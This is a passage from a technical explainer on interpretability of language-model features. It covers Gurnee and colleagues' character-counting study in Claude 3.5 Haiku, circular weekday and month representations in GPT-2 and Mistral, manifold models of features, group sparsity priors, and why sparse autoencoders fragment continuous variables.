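A tiling is more useful if it also helps explain a computation, and the line-breaking study by Gurnee and colleagues is the most detailed test of whether it does. Emails, source code and court rulings often limit lines to a fixed width. To predict the next token in such text, a model has to estimate whether the next word fits on the current line. In one prompt, the limit is 50 characters and the current line reaches 42 after the word "called". Adding "aluminum" would bring it to 52, counting the space before the word and the period after it. Claude 3.5 Haiku assigns a probability of 0.79 to a line break.

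The input does not include the width or the count. For systematic tests, Gurnee and colleagues removed the line breaks from ordinary prose and rewrapped it at 28 widths, from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, the model predicted breaks in the right places with high probability at every width.

The researchers began with sparse latents from a crosscoder with 10 million latents. A crosscoder is a relative of the SAE that covers several layers at once. Two latents that were active on "called" seemed to respond to positions of about 35 to 55 and 45 to 65 characters. When the researchers averaged every latent's activity at each position, they found ten whose activity rose and fell smoothly along the line. These latents cover wider ranges toward the end of the line, and at most positions two of them are active.

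Next, they averaged the model's activations at each count from 1 to 150. Six principal components explained 95% of the variance among these averages. In those six dimensions, the averages formed a twisting curve, which keeps neighboring counts further apart than a straight line of the same extent would. Reconstructing the activations from the ten latents alone gave nearly the same curve, with slight kinks at the latents' own directions, because the reconstruction approximates a smooth curve with short pieces joined end to end. A linear probe also predicted the count with an R² of 0.985, so a researcher who used only the probe might have concluded that the model stores the count along a single direction.

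The dictionary uses ten latents for a curve in six dimensions, only four more than the number of dimensions, and the latents are easy to order by position. In this case, at least, they tile the curve cleanly.

#### Testing the curve

Gurnee and colleagues ran two interventions to test whether the model uses this curve. In the first, they set the activation's component in the count subspace to zero in one early layer. The loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token, rose considerably only where the next token was a line break. For comparison, they also removed a random subspace of the same size.

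In the second, they took the prompt about aluminum, subtracted the average activation for its true count and added the average for another count. They did this in three adjacent early layers for the last two tokens, keeping those tokens' counts six characters apart as in the original. Changing only the six-dimensional part changed whether the model broke the line.

Both interventions act on the subspace, not on individual latents. They show that the model uses the curve the latents reconstruct, which supports the latents as a group, but not that the model treats the ten ranges as units.

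#### Comparing the count with the width

The model has to compare the count with the width of earlier lines to calculate how much room is left. It does this in attention heads, the parts of the model that move information between tokens. A head multiplies the current token's activation by one matrix to get a query, and each earlier token's activation by another to get a key. The larger the inner product of query and key, the more information the head moves from that earlier token to the current one.

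Line-break tokens have their own latents for the width of the line they end. Gurnee and colleagues describe boundary heads, whose matrices rotate the curve of counts against the curve of widths so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. The inner product is therefore greatest when the line is almost full, whatever its width. If count and width each lay along one direction, the head could only multiply the two numbers, and the product would keep growing as the line got longer instead of peaking near the limit.

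A single boundary head isn't enough to identify how many characters remain, since one such head gives similar outputs for 5 and 17. The model has several boundary heads, each with a different offset, and the sum of three heads' outputs forms a curve on which the numbers of remaining characters are evenly spaced. Two dimensions contain 92% of the curve's variance.

Near the end of the network, the model represents the number of characters remaining in the line and the length of the next word in almost perpendicular subspaces. A flat boundary can then separate the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't. On real text, such a boundary scored 0.91 at predicting line breaks, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some of the error occurs because the model can't always predict the next word.

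The model builds the count from many small contributions. The output of each important head in the first layer lies almost on a straight line, and the outputs form a curve only when added together. Five heads in that layer predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads across the first two layers reach 0.97.

Gurnee and colleagues also used the mechanism to interfere with the model's predictions. Heads that normally link one line break to the previous one sometimes attend instead to "@@", a string that marks positions in listings of code changes. Inserting "@@" into the aluminum prompt disrupted the prediction of a line break, although it did not make the line longer. They tried 180 two-character strings. Most had a moderate effect, but a few, mainly ones associated with code, had a large one. The size of the effect correlated with how far a string drew the counting heads away from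 their usual targets.

### The price of each description

Gurnee and colleagues think latents and curves describe the same object. The discrete description represents the position as the set of active latents and their strengths, and a boundary head as a table of weights between count latents and width latents. The geometric description represents the position as a point on a curve and the head as a rotation.

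The discrete version is more complicated, which Gurnee and colleagues call a "complexity tax". Latents describe the computation accurately but break it into many small pieces. If ten latents covered the count and another ten the width, a single head's comparison would take a table of a hundred weights. A reader could check every weight without noticing that together they make up one rotation.

The geometric version takes work and requires knowing what to look for. The researchers could draw the curve because they could compute the character count for any text and sort the activations by it. They expect this to be much harder for concepts that nobody can measure on a scale. For the parts of the task that involve word meaning, they relied entirely on latents.

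The researchers also first tried using probes and interventions without latents, and made little progress. They had not realized that the count and the width were separate variables, or that the model stores the width only on line-break tokens. They discovered both by studying latents, but this took time because dozens of latents looked vaguely related to line breaks, and their roles became clear only on the specially wrapped text. This is a strong practical argument for tiled latents, but more as a way to find the mechanism than as the final description of it.

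Gurnee and colleagues found that dictionaries of different sizes learned very similar ranges. If the dictionary alone determined the resolution, larger dictionaries should have divided the line into narrower ranges. The researchers suspect that the start of the line, where the count has to begin, anchors the pattern. They did find some splitting of another kind. Of three latents active between about 20 and 45 characters, one responded at all line widths, one mainly in wide lines, and one mainly near the line's end.

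The stability that Gurnee and colleagues report is some evidence that the latents are more than one arbitrary division among many. They claim it only for their own case, and it may not hold elsewhere, since the weekday and month latents in GPT-2 did split as the dictionaries grew.

### Recovering the neighbors

The obvious objection to describing a variable as a family of latents is that the description does not record which latents represent neighboring values. An SAE's latents come in no particular order, so latent 4,017 may stand for March and latent 29,530 for April. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the dictionary in sparse coding is typically unordered, so the code loses the topology of what it represents. Earlier researchers had dealt with the problem by laying the dictionary out on a fixed two-dimensional grid and grouping elements that tended to be active together. Chen and colleagues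 wanted to learn the layout from the data.

Their sparse manifold transform has two steps. Ordinary sparse coding first turns each input into a list of coefficients z. The elements of the dictionary act as landmarks on the manifold. A learned matrix P then compresses the list into a shorter vector, Pz. To find P, they used video, where an edge that moves or turns passes smoothly from one landmark to the next. They looked for a P such that each frame's vector lies close to the midpoint between its neighbors':

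Pzₜ ≈ ½·Pzₜ₋₁ + ½·Pzₜ₊₁.

A further constraint rules out the trivial solution in which P is zero. Each column of P corresponds to one dictionary element, and the smaller the angle between two columns, the closer their elements are on the manifold.

Chen and colleagues trained a dictionary of 4,000 elements on video patches of 20 by 20 pixels and compressed the coefficients to 200 numbers. The sparse coefficients changed abruptly from frame to frame, while the compressed vectors changed smoothly and still allowed a good reconstruction of the images. For 500 elements, they compared the nine nearest neighbors in the compressed space with the nine nearest in pixel space, and found that the neighbors in the compressed space were more alike in length and orientation. They could therefore recover the order of the elements with the help of timing information that the dictionary does not contain.

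*Minimalistic Unsupervised Learning with the Sparse Manifold Transform* (2022) includes an example in which tiling produces the most extreme kind of shattering, with each point activating only one dictionary element. The second step, which uses information about which data points are close together, still produces a space in which one can look up a point's neighbors.

The transform also shows that tiling can represent several values of a variable at once. An image patch often contains several edges, so it corresponds to several points on the manifold of edges, which a single pair of coordinates can't represent. Suppose an activation contains both January and March, each as a unit vector on the circle of months. In the plane, their sum is identical to February scaled by 1.73, so the two months can't be recovered from it. A code with separate latents for January and March could keep them apart,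 provided that the network stores the months in more than two dimensions.

Chen and colleagues demonstrated this on a disc covered with 300 landmarks. Two numbers are enough to locate one point on the disc. With 21 numbers, they could recover four points at once, though each might shift slightly.

Applying the second step to a language model is harder because most variables don't change steadily through text as they can in video. The year, for example, doesn't advance steadily from one sentence to the next. The character count is an exception, since it rises with each token until the line ends. For other variables, the order has to be inferred from the directions of the dictionary's latents and when they are active. In GPT-2, the directions of latents for years and politicians were in rough historical order. Latents that are often active together may also be neighbors, but Bhalla and colleagues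 warn that the method has to suit the kind of tiling, because shattering and dilution produce different statistical patterns.

Goodfire likewise says that one can use a group of latents to reconstruct a manifold that none of them covers alone. So the objection shows only that a list of latents is incomplete without their order, not that tiling destroys that order. Researchers still have to find out which latents form a family. Gurnee and colleagues did so by sorting activity along a variable they already knew, and they ask for methods that would find such structure without knowing the variable in advance.

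Even a complete and correctly ordered family of features could represent either one variable or several related ones. Olah suggests looking for continuity. If a network represents "midnight on Tuesday" as a point between Tuesday and Wednesday, this would be some evidence for a single multi-dimensional feature rather than a collection of seven days.

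## The case for treating a continuous variable as one unit

Some researchers would give up the list of latents. They argue that a date is one thing, so it should be described by one unit that is either present or absent and has coordinates for its value. Putting twelve month latents in the right order would improve the description, but it would still use twelve parts for something the network represents as one. Bhalla and colleagues conclude that interpretability should treat geometric objects as basic units, as well as single directions.

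This view needs a criterion for what counts as one unit, because even two unrelated features span a plane.

### When several dimensions make one feature

Engels and colleagues define a feature as a function that assigns a list of numbers to each input it applies to. A feature with more than one number is reducible if its coordinates can be rotated and shifted, then split into two parts, a and b, that meet either of two conditions.

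The first is that the parts are independent, so that p(a, b) = p(a)·p(b). Knowing one part then tells you nothing about the other. Engels and colleagues suggest latitude and longitude as a possible example. The second is that the feature is a mixture. In slightly different letters,

p(a, b) = w·p₁(a)·δ(b) + (1 − w)·p₂(a, b),

where δ(b) fixes b at zero and the two distributions do not overlap. Some share w of the inputs then uses only part a. Their example is the breed of a dog, if each breed has its own direction. A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift makes it meet either condition.

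The twelve perpendicular month directions form a mixture, because the April coordinate is zero in every other month. Dates spread smoothly around a circle are irreducible, because one coordinate narrows the other down to at most two values however you rotate the axes, and no straight line contains more than two points of the circle. So irreducibility depends on how a network arranges its activations as well as on the variable, and the months could be one feature in one network and twelve in another.

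Real data rarely fit the definition exactly. Taken literally, the definition also makes any finite set of points a mixture, since a line through two of the seven weekdays contains a share of the inputs. Engels and colleagues therefore use two scores. The separability index is the smallest amount of information, in bits, that one part of the feature gives about the other across all rotations. The mixture index is the largest share of points that fits into a thin band around a straight line, with a half-width of 0.1 times the points' typical distance from the line. An irreducible feature should have a high separability index and a low mixture index.

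The weekdays in GPT-2 scored 0.95 bits and had a mixture index of 0.475. Points spread evenly around a perfect circle would have a mixture index of about 0.22, so the weekdays are less evenly spread than that, but they still did better on both scores than typical groups of latents.

The criterion can also give unintuitive results. If latitude and longitude were independent, a place would count as two features, whereas Bhalla and colleagues treat places as one surface. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that the criterion is purely statistical. They considered an alternative that tests whether intervening on the parts can reproduce the effect of intervening on the whole, but it requires choosing a set of prompts first, which rules out an open-ended search.

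### Rings in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B

Engels and colleagues used ordinary SAEs to search for irreducible features. They grouped latents with similar decoder directions, reconstructed the activations from one group at a time, and examined the shape of the result. On artificial data with two circles in perpendicular planes, the method recovered both circles almost exactly.

In GPT-2, they sorted about 25,000 latents from layer 7 into 1,000 groups and inspected roughly half of the groups. Three formed rings with the values in order: the weekdays, the months and the years of the twentieth century. These came 9th, 28th and 15th when they ranked all 1,000 groups by a combination of the two scores. Another way of combining the scores moved the months down to 105th, so the ranking is more useful for choosing which groups to inspect than for deciding whether a particular group should be treated as one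 unit.

Researchers also found rings for weekdays and months in Mistral 7B, an open language model with 7 billion parameters. On these rings, the representation of "weekend" lay between Saturday and Sunday, and that of "winter" between December and January. A description with seven day features would need an eighth for "weekend", while a ring already has a position for it.

Engels and colleagues inspected about 2,000 groups in Mistral and saw no other clearly irreducible features that they could interpret. They don't know whether such features are rare, whether most have more than two dimensions, or whether their clustering missed them. So although the rings are good evidence about a few calendar variables, they are weak evidence about how much of a network consists of such units.

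The rings usually appeared in the second and third principal components, because the first tracked intensity. Engels and colleagues suggest the whole shape is closer to a cone. Strength and value can vary separately on a cone, as they can on the circle of months, which fits the idea of treating the variable as one unit with coordinates.

### Moving a weekday around its circle

A ring in a plot could be a by-product that the network never uses, so Engels and colleagues looked for tasks that require moving around the ring. They gave models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is", covering every starting day or month and every duration up to a full cycle.

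| Model | Weekday prompts correct | Month prompts correct |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 of 49 | 143 of 144 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 of 49 | 125 of 144 |
| GPT-2 | 8 of 49 | 10 of 144 |

GPT-2 has the rings but can't do the task, so a model can have a ring without being able to calculate with it. The two larger models do very poorly on the same arithmetic in abstract form, such as 5 + 3 modulo 7.

For these two, the researchers took the activations at the token naming the starting day, reduced them to their first five principal components, and trained a linear probe to map them onto a circle. To change Monday to Thursday, they set the circular part of the activation to Thursday's point. They replaced everything else with its average over all prompts, so that the model could not get the answer from any other trace of Monday. Then they compared the logits, the model's scores for possible next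 tokens, for the old and new answers.

In the early layers, moving the point around the circle changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with the one for the new day. It usually worked better than replacing only the five components. The researchers ran 294 such interventions per layer for weekdays and 1,584 for months. The effect faded in later layers, after the model had copied the starting day to the last token of the prompt.

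They also tried the plane identified by the group of SAE latents. At layer 8 of Mistral, the probe's circle brought the old answer's logit to an average of 2.58 below the new one's, compared with 2.01 for the SAE's plane. When they reused both at layer 6, the layer 8 probe had almost no effect, leaving the old answer's logit 0.03 above the new one's, while the SAE's plane still brought it to 2.32 below. The plane from the group of latents therefore carried over from layer 8 to layer 6 better than the probe's did.

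Next, the researchers set the activation to points across the plane, from the center out to twice the circle's radius. They conclude from Mistral's answers that the angle encodes the day.

The answer seems to lie on a circle too. The main principal components at the last token show no clear pattern for the answer, so Engels and colleagues used regression to subtract everything that the starting day or the duration could explain separately. The remainder at layer 25 of Mistral formed a clear ring ordered by the answer. They take this as a hint that the model adds angles, although they did not work out the algorithm.

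These experiments show that a two-dimensional part of the activation encodes the starting day and that later layers use it. They don't show whether that part is one continuous variable, because a model that had learned seven directions in a plane and responded to whichever was nearest could give much the same answers.

The most directly relevant test used times of day. Engels and colleagues gave Mistral phrases such as "very early on Tuesday" and "very late on Tuesday", and projected the layer 30 activations onto the plane of the unmodified weekdays. The early version lay closer to Monday and the late version closer to Wednesday. "Morning" and "evening" gave similar results. This is the continuity that Olah had suggested looking for, but they only plotted the results and did not check whether later layers use the shift. The weekday circle was also challenged in 2026.

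### An activation as a sum of points

If variables are units, a theory also has to explain how many of them share one activation. Bhalla and colleagues use a model they call an additive mixture of manifolds:

x = Σ mᵢ, with one point mᵢ from each active manifold Mᵢ,

where only a few of the many manifolds are active at once. For a sentence about a cold Tuesday in March, the activation would be the sum of a point on the temperature curve, a point on the ring of weekdays, a point on the ring of months, and whatever else the sentence involves.

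The on/off model is a special case of the manifold model in which every manifold is a ray, a half-line that starts at zero and runs along a fixed direction dᵢ. Each point on the ray is zᵢdᵢ with zᵢ at least zero, and the sum over rays is an ordinary sparse code. People who favor manifolds can therefore accept that many features are simple directions and deny only that all of them are. However, the broader model is harder to refute, because it fits everything that the narrower one fits. Bhalla and colleagues use the broader model to define terms precisely, without asserting that networks follow it.

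The model takes one point from each active manifold, so it does not cover an activation that contains both January and March. Separate latents might keep the two months apart.

Units with several dimensions also take up more room, which might seem to threaten superposition. Engels and colleagues proved that the number of nearly perpendicular subspaces still grows exponentially with the length of the activation vector. For single directions, the number is at least e^(C·d·δ²), where d is that length, δ is the overlap allowed between directions, and C is a constant. For subspaces of b dimensions, their lower bound is

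(1/b)·e^(C′·d·δ²/b²).

Going from one dimension to three thus divides the exponent by nine, apart from the change in the constant. If the lower bound is close to the true value, a network would benefit from representing each variable in as few dimensions as possible. The upper bound is much higher, though, so the actual reduction may be smaller.

### What distance on a manifold means

A unit with internal coordinates is useful only if positions inside it mean something. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) tried to define that meaning in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*. They define a feature as a set of values with a distance between each pair. An on/off feature has a single value. In a hierarchy, distance is measured along the branches of a tree, and for dates it is measured around the year.

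Modell and colleagues write an activation as

x = Σ ρᵢvᵢ,

where ρᵢ is a number giving the strength of feature i and vᵢ is a vector of length one whose direction depends on the feature's value. Presence and value thus have separate symbols. For an on/off feature, vᵢ never changes.

Their first hypothesis is that values and directions correspond one to one and that the direction changes continuously with the value. If so, the directions have the same topology as the variable. A timeline must form an unbroken curve and the cycle of the year must form a closed loop, though either can bend.

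The second hypothesis brings in distance. It holds that, for nearby values, the cosine similarity of two directions depends only on the distance D between the values:

cosine similarity = g(D²), where g falls as the distance grows from zero.

For two vectors of length one, the squared distance between them is 2 minus twice their cosine similarity. For a short step, this is about −2g′(0)·D², so the step in activation space has a length of about √(−2g′(0))·D. Adding up many short steps gives their theorem:

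length along the curve = √(−2g′(0)) × length in the variable.

For dates evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, the factor that converts days to distance along the circle is 2π/365, so each day moves the activation by about 0.017. January and July, six months apart, are separated by 2 in a straight line and 3.14 along the circle. Only the distance along the circle is six times that for one month. If the hypotheses hold, someone who knows the curve can recover the distances between values without knowing g.

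The same researchers tested this on two sets of text embeddings from OpenAI (vectors that a model assigns to whole texts), one for color names and one for the days of the year. They also used GPT-2's representations of twentieth-century years, which Engels and colleagues had extracted. To estimate the distance between two points along a curve, they linked each point to its nearest neighbors and added up the lengths of the links along the path.

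The years were almost perfectly in order along the curve, with a rank correlation above 0.99, but recent years were further apart. Modell and colleagues then replaced the year with log(2019 − year), counting back from GPT-2's release. Distances between years on this scale had a correlation of 0.99 with distances along the curve. On the log scale, 1990 and 1999 are as far apart as 1900 and 1937. For dates, an ordinary circular calendar gave a correlation of 0.97. Colors fitted a circle of hues only weakly.

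The 0.99 result for years is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers chose the logarithmic scale after an even one had failed. Someone who can choose any scale can make almost any ordered curve look evenly spaced by measuring the variable by distance along the curve. The fit is still informative, since the formula is simple and a model might well distinguish recent years more finely. In a stronger test, researchers would choose the scale before looking at the activations.

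The curves also used more dimensions than their topology requires. Modell and colleagues replotted the weekday and month rings from Mistral in three dimensions and found that they bend into the third. They propose that more bends let later layers read more functions of the same variable. The next layer begins by taking weighted sums of the activation's entries. If a temperature t is represented only by a coordinate proportional to t, such a sum can only rise or fall steadily with temperature. Adding a coordinate proportional to t² lets the sum peak at mild temperatures.

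This makes it harder to say what the unit includes. For the embeddings, Modell and colleagues found simple distances only after keeping just the first few principal components, and the discarded components often had clear structure too. They suspect that similarity in a model is much richer than a calendar or a color wheel can capture. A unit for dates might then include associations with seasons, holidays and school terms, and a researcher who keeps only the ring would leave out part of it.

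### Presence and value need different priors

If an activation is a sum of points on a few manifolds, recovering them means finding which manifolds are active and where on each one the point lies. The choice of active manifolds should be sparse, but the position on a manifold needn't be. If the position represents a date, for example, there is no reason for values near zero to be more likely than others. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) bases a derivation on this distinction, of the same kind as Lewicki and Olshausen's derivation of the L1 penalty from a Laplacian distribution.

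They give each variable a block of b perpendicular directions, collected in Dg, and a list of b coordinates zg. The noise is Gaussian with variance σ². Each block independently has a spike-and-slab prior:

- With probability 1 − π, all its coordinates are exactly zero. This is the spike.
- With probability π, the block is active, and its coordinates are equally likely to be anywhere in a ball of radius R. This is the slab.

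To find the most probable coordinates for an activation, one minimizes the negative logarithm of the prior plus that of the noise. An inactive block contributes −log(1 − π). An active block contributes −log π + log V, where V is the volume of the ball, because the uniform density inside it is 1/V. The difference between the two is what it costs to switch a block on. Multiplying everything by σ² gives

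½·‖x − Σ zgDg‖² + λ·(number of active blocks), with λ = σ²·log(V·(1 − π)/π).

The penalty for an active block is the same whatever its coordinates are, as long as they stay within the ball.

By contrast, a penalty on individual coordinates depends on the choice of axes. On the circle of months with the axes used earlier, December lies along one axis and has an L1 penalty of 1, while January has a penalty of cos 30° + sin 30°, or 1.37. January is no less likely than December, and rotating the axes by 30 degrees would reverse the order. Fel and colleagues argue that the axes inside a block are arbitrary, so the penalty on a block should depend only on the length of zg, which rotation doesn't change.

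One of the derivation's two main assumptions is that each manifold has a low embedding dimension. The loop through the twelve perpendicular month directions would not meet this assumption, because it would need a block of size twelve. Fel and colleagues expect trained networks to avoid such cases, because large subspaces would overlap and interfere. However, the folding described by Olah, and by Modell and colleagues, tends to raise the embedding dimension.

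The other is the uniform slab, which spreads probability over the whole disc inside the circle of months, although the months lie on the rim. The prior therefore describes a plane in which activity occurs, and the shape of the curve has to come from the data. Fel and colleagues point out that the choice of slab is not essential. A Gaussian slab gives the same penalty per block plus a penalty on the squared length of zg, and a Laplacian distribution on the length gives a penalty proportional to the length. Both favor weak activity over strong without favoring any direction.

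The exact size of λ is less reliable than the form of the penalty. The formula compares the probability of a single point, zero, with a density spread over a volume, so λ depends on the units of the activations. It also grows with b, because the volume grows as R to the power b. Fel and colleagues interpret this growth as a penalty on extra dimensions, which better reconstruction must justify.

The argument also assumes that activations are made of blocks with several directions each. If each block has only one direction, the same steps lead to the ordinary L0 penalty on single units. The derivation shows which penalty suits activations made of blocks, but we need evidence such as the weekday rings to show that real activations have this structure.

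### Older versions of the idea

The separation of presence from value is older than SAEs, and one line of this work began with the same photographs and brain cells as sparse coding. Some cells in the visual cortex respond to an edge at one position and angle. Others, called complex cells, respond to the angle but tolerate small shifts in position. Earlier methods had looked for single filters with independent outputs. Hyvärinen and Hoyer (2000), in *Emergence of Phase- and Shift-Invariant Features by Decomposition of Natural Images*, instead divided the filters into small groups, each spanning a subspace, and made the lengths of an image's projections onto these subspaces as independent as possible. This produced units like complex cells.

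The length indicates whether an edge of some kind is present, and the direction within the subspace gives its exact position. Hyvärinen and Hoyer wanted units that respond to an edge regardless of its position, so they kept the length as the feature. Identifying which month a sentence mentions also requires the direction.

Cadieu and Olshausen (2008), in *Learning Transformational Invariants from Natural Movies*, combined sparse coding with continuous variables. The first layer of their model describes an image sparsely using local amplitudes and phases, which amount to a length and an angle for each pair of directions. A second layer learns how the phases change together over time. When something moves across the picture, the amplitude can stay steady while the phase advances. Olshausen had helped create the 1996 sparse code, so this extension came from within the sparse coding tradition.

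Statisticians began using blocks for a practical reason: a factor in a regression, such as a person's region, may need several variables to represent its categories, and it makes little sense to keep some of them and drop others. *Model selection and estimation in regression with grouped variables* (Yuan and Lin, 2006) extended the lasso, the standard regression method with an L1 penalty, to select whole factors. The group lasso penalizes the sum of the blocks' lengths, ‖z₁‖ + ‖z₂‖ + …, and this penalty can set an entire block to zero.

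The group lasso still causes shrinkage, but this shrinkage is less harmful because it preserves the vector's direction. For example, January has coordinates 0.87 and 0.5 on the circle of months. An L1 penalty that subtracts 0.2 from each coordinate leaves 0.67 and 0.3, which turns the vector almost 6 degrees toward December, or about six days. A group penalty that subtracts 0.2 from the vector's length keeps the date correct and only makes its strength too low.

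Signal processing offers the closest precedent for the dispute about tiling. Many signals consist of a few copies of a known waveform, each starting at an arbitrary time. In *Recovery of Sparse Translation-Invariant Signals With Continuous Basis Pursuit*, Ekanadham, Tranchina and Simoncelli (2011) observe that most methods represent the continuous range of starting times with a finite dictionary of shifted copies, which is a tiling of time. In *Sparse Decomposition of Transformation-Invariant Signals with Continuous Basis Pursuit* (2011), they argue that this approach ignores the continuous structure and so limits how sparse the solution can be.

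A coarse grid puts the waveform at the wrong time, unless the method adds further copies to correct the error. A fine grid makes neighboring copies so similar that it is hard to tell which to use. In *Sparse Spikes Deconvolution on Thin Grids*, Duval and Peyré (2015) describe the ordinary lasso as moving each starting time to the nearest grid point, whereas continuous basis pursuit interpolates linearly between grid points. It adds auxiliary elements to the dictionary and treats the coefficients as interpolation weights. On a test problem, Ekanadham and colleagues used this method to obtain much sparser solutions with a smaller dictionary and no loss of accuracy.

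The circle of months shows why this resembles a block. One direction points to January, and a second is the direction in which the activation moves as the date advances from there. Together they span the plane of the circle, so they can represent every date in the year.

In the signal-processing problem, however, the researchers knew beforehand that the hidden variable was a shift in time, and they could calculate how any shift would change the waveform. An interpretability researcher has to work out from the activations which variables exist, how many dimensions each one needs and which directions belong together.

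## Whether the training objective causes the fragmentation

An SAE has no units with internal coordinates, so it has to represent a date using latents, and training favors the arrangement with the lowest loss. The explainer *Geometry of Features Learned by Language Models* argues that this leads to fragmentation. If two latents spanned the plane of a circular variable, both would have to be active for nearly every value. That increases the sparsity penalty, so the dictionary is likely to learn many latents instead. A circle is simple enough that we can calculate whether this argument holds, and the answer depends on the penalty used.

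### The price of a circle

Place n latents of length one evenly around a circle of radius 1, and suppose that the encoder always finds the best activity levels. Any point between two neighboring latents is a weighted sum of the two. If the point lies at an angle φ from the middle of the gap, the weights add up to cos φ / cos(π/n). This is exactly 1 at a latent's own direction and largest halfway between two latents. The average around the circle is

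mean L1 cost = tan(π/n) / (π/n).

If only one latent may be active, it misses a point at an angle φ from its own direction by at least sin φ. The mean squared error is then

1/2 − sin(2π/n) / (4π/n).

| Latents on the circle | Mean L1 cost of exact reconstruction | Mean squared error, one active | Mean squared error, two active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.27 | 0.18 | 0 |
| 8 | 1.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 24 | 1.006 | 0.006 | 0 |

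An L1 penalty rewards tiling only slightly. The activities of unit-length latents must add up to at least the length of the vector they rebuild, so the penalty can't fall below 1 for a unit-length vector. Going from four latents to infinitely many reduces the penalty by at most 21%, and 24 latents achieve nearly all of that reduction. Michaud and colleagues saw this effect when they trained L1-penalized SAEs on points from a circle. The loss fell gradually as more latents each covered a shorter arc, and it leveled off only after the circle had dozens of latents.

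With a fixed number of active latents, the benefit of adding more latents to the dictionary depends on how many can be active for the date. If only one can, going from four latents to 24 cuts the error by a factor of about 30. If two can, four latents already give zero error, so adding more doesn't help. An L0 penalty adds λ to the loss for each active latent, so the loss is 2λ with two active latents and λ plus the error with one. With eight latents on the circle, using one active latent gives a lower average loss whenever λ is above 0.05.

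The explainer's argument therefore holds for L1 and often for L0, but not for a TopK SAE that can spare two active latents for the date. However, the K active latents have to represent everything in the activation, so using a second one for the date leaves one fewer for other features.

This pressure also applies to discrete variables. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) give the example of a network that represents three colors and three shapes. Six latents can describe every colored shape with two active at a time, but nine latents, one for each combination, can do it with only one active. They also trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of a first and found that many latents broke down into simpler parts. A latent for Einstein, for instance, split into parts for scientists, Germany and famous people.

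### Competition between variables

A real dictionary has to represent much more than one circle, so every latent it uses for dates is unavailable for something else. Michaud and colleagues model this competition by adapting Brill's account of how a network of limited size divides its capacity among tasks of unequal frequency (*Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution*, 2024).

Let pᵢ be the share of inputs on which feature i is present, nᵢ the number of latents that serve it, and Lᵢ(nᵢ) the loss that remains when it is present, including the sparsity penalty. An ideal SAE with N latents then minimizes

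Σ pᵢ·Lᵢ(nᵢ), with Σ nᵢ = N.

The loss splits up in this way only if each latent is used for a single feature, its direction lies in that feature's subspace, and the subspaces of different features are perpendicular. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that real features violate these assumptions, but make them for convenience.

If every feature is simply on or off, one latent is enough for each. The N latents then go to the N most frequent features, and every additional latent finds a new one. A manifold can keep absorbing latents. Suppose that the frequency of features falls as pᵢ ∝ i^−(1+α), where i = 1 is the most frequent, and that the loss on each falls as n^−β. In the best allocation, one more latent saves the same amount wherever it goes. That saving is β·pᵢ·nᵢ^−(1+β), and making it equal for all features gives

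nᵢ ∝ i^−γ, with γ = (1 + α)/(1 + β).

When β is greater than α, γ is below 1. The terms i^−γ then add up to an ever larger total, so no small group of features can hold on to a fixed share of the latents, and the number of features found grows in proportion to N. When β is less than α, the total converges. The most frequent features keep a fixed share however large the dictionary becomes, and

features found ∝ N^((1+β)/(1+α)).

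With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, the exponent is 0.7, so increasing the number of latents tenfold yields only about five times as many features. In this regime, which Michaud and colleagues call pathological, about a third of all latents represent the single most frequent feature.

One manifold is enough to cause the fragmentation. In a simulation, only the most frequent feature improved gradually with more latents, and all the others were on/off features with α = 0.5. With β far below α, an SAE with 100 million latents found 3 million features. Setting β = 0.05 gives about this result. The last latent on the manifold then reduces the loss by 0.05·n^−1.05, and the rarest feature found reduces it by i^−1.5. These two reductions are equal when the manifold has n = 97 million latents and the SAE finds about i = 3 million features.

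Michaud and colleagues measured a β of about 0.05 when they trained SAEs on hyperspheres, the higher-dimensional counterparts of a circle, with 6 to 8 dimensions. This probably understates the exponent that matters for the allocation, because their loss includes a sparsity penalty that more latents can reduce only so far. The part of the penalty that remains flattens the measured slope without changing how much the next latent reduces the loss.

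On the circle, the part of the loss that more latents can remove falls roughly as 3.3/n², either under an L1 penalty or with one active latent, so the exponent β is 2. This agrees with Brill's rule that the loss on a manifold of intrinsic dimension D falls as n^(−c/D), where c is at least 2. By that rule, β would be below 0.5 only for manifolds with more than four intrinsic dimensions.

If β is instead set to 2 in the simulation's formula, the manifold would take only about 13,000 of the 100 million latents, leaving nearly all of them for other features. Dates, hues and temperatures are therefore unlikely to crowd out other features, although 13,000 latents for a single circle would still be extreme fragmentation. The model's pathological regime concerns only crowding out, which is a separate problem from fragmentation.

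In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) made 150 artificial manifolds with 4 to 16 intrinsic dimensions and different amounts of bending. They trained separate TopK SAEs on each manifold, with 256 to 4,096 latents, 32 of them active at a time. Among the curved manifolds with at least seven dimensions, the number of dimensions alone explained 82% of the variation in how fast the error fell as the dictionary grew. Bending explained only 9% of that variation, but 51% of the variation in the error remaining at 4,096 latents.

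The SAEs reconstructed flat manifolds almost perfectly, because 32 active latents are more than enough to span them. Zaher and colleagues left out curved manifolds with six or fewer dimensions for a similar reason. A six-dimensional manifold can bend to second order in up to 21 further directions, for a total of 27, which is still below 32. When the limit on active latents is fixed, finer tiling helps if a manifold occupies more directions than the number of latents that can be active for it, and the same rule applies to the circle.

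### When strength varies

The experiments above placed every point on the circle at the same distance from zero. In real activations, a variable's strength varies as well as its value, as on the weekday cones that Engels and colleagues described. Michaud and colleagues repeated their artificial-data experiments with points between 0.5 and 2 from zero. The loss stopped falling once the SAE had about twice as many latents as the variable's embedding dimension, instead of continuing to improve gradually. This happened both with an L1 penalty and with learned thresholds. The latents had probably formed a basis, with one latent for each direction along each axis, or four for a circle. Michaud and colleagues consider this result the strongest argument against the pathological regime.

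The encoder offers a possible reason, although they did not test it. Suppose a latent pointing at angle φ is active when a weighted sum of the inputs exceeds a threshold b. At distance r from zero and angle θ, that means

r·cos(θ − φ) > b,

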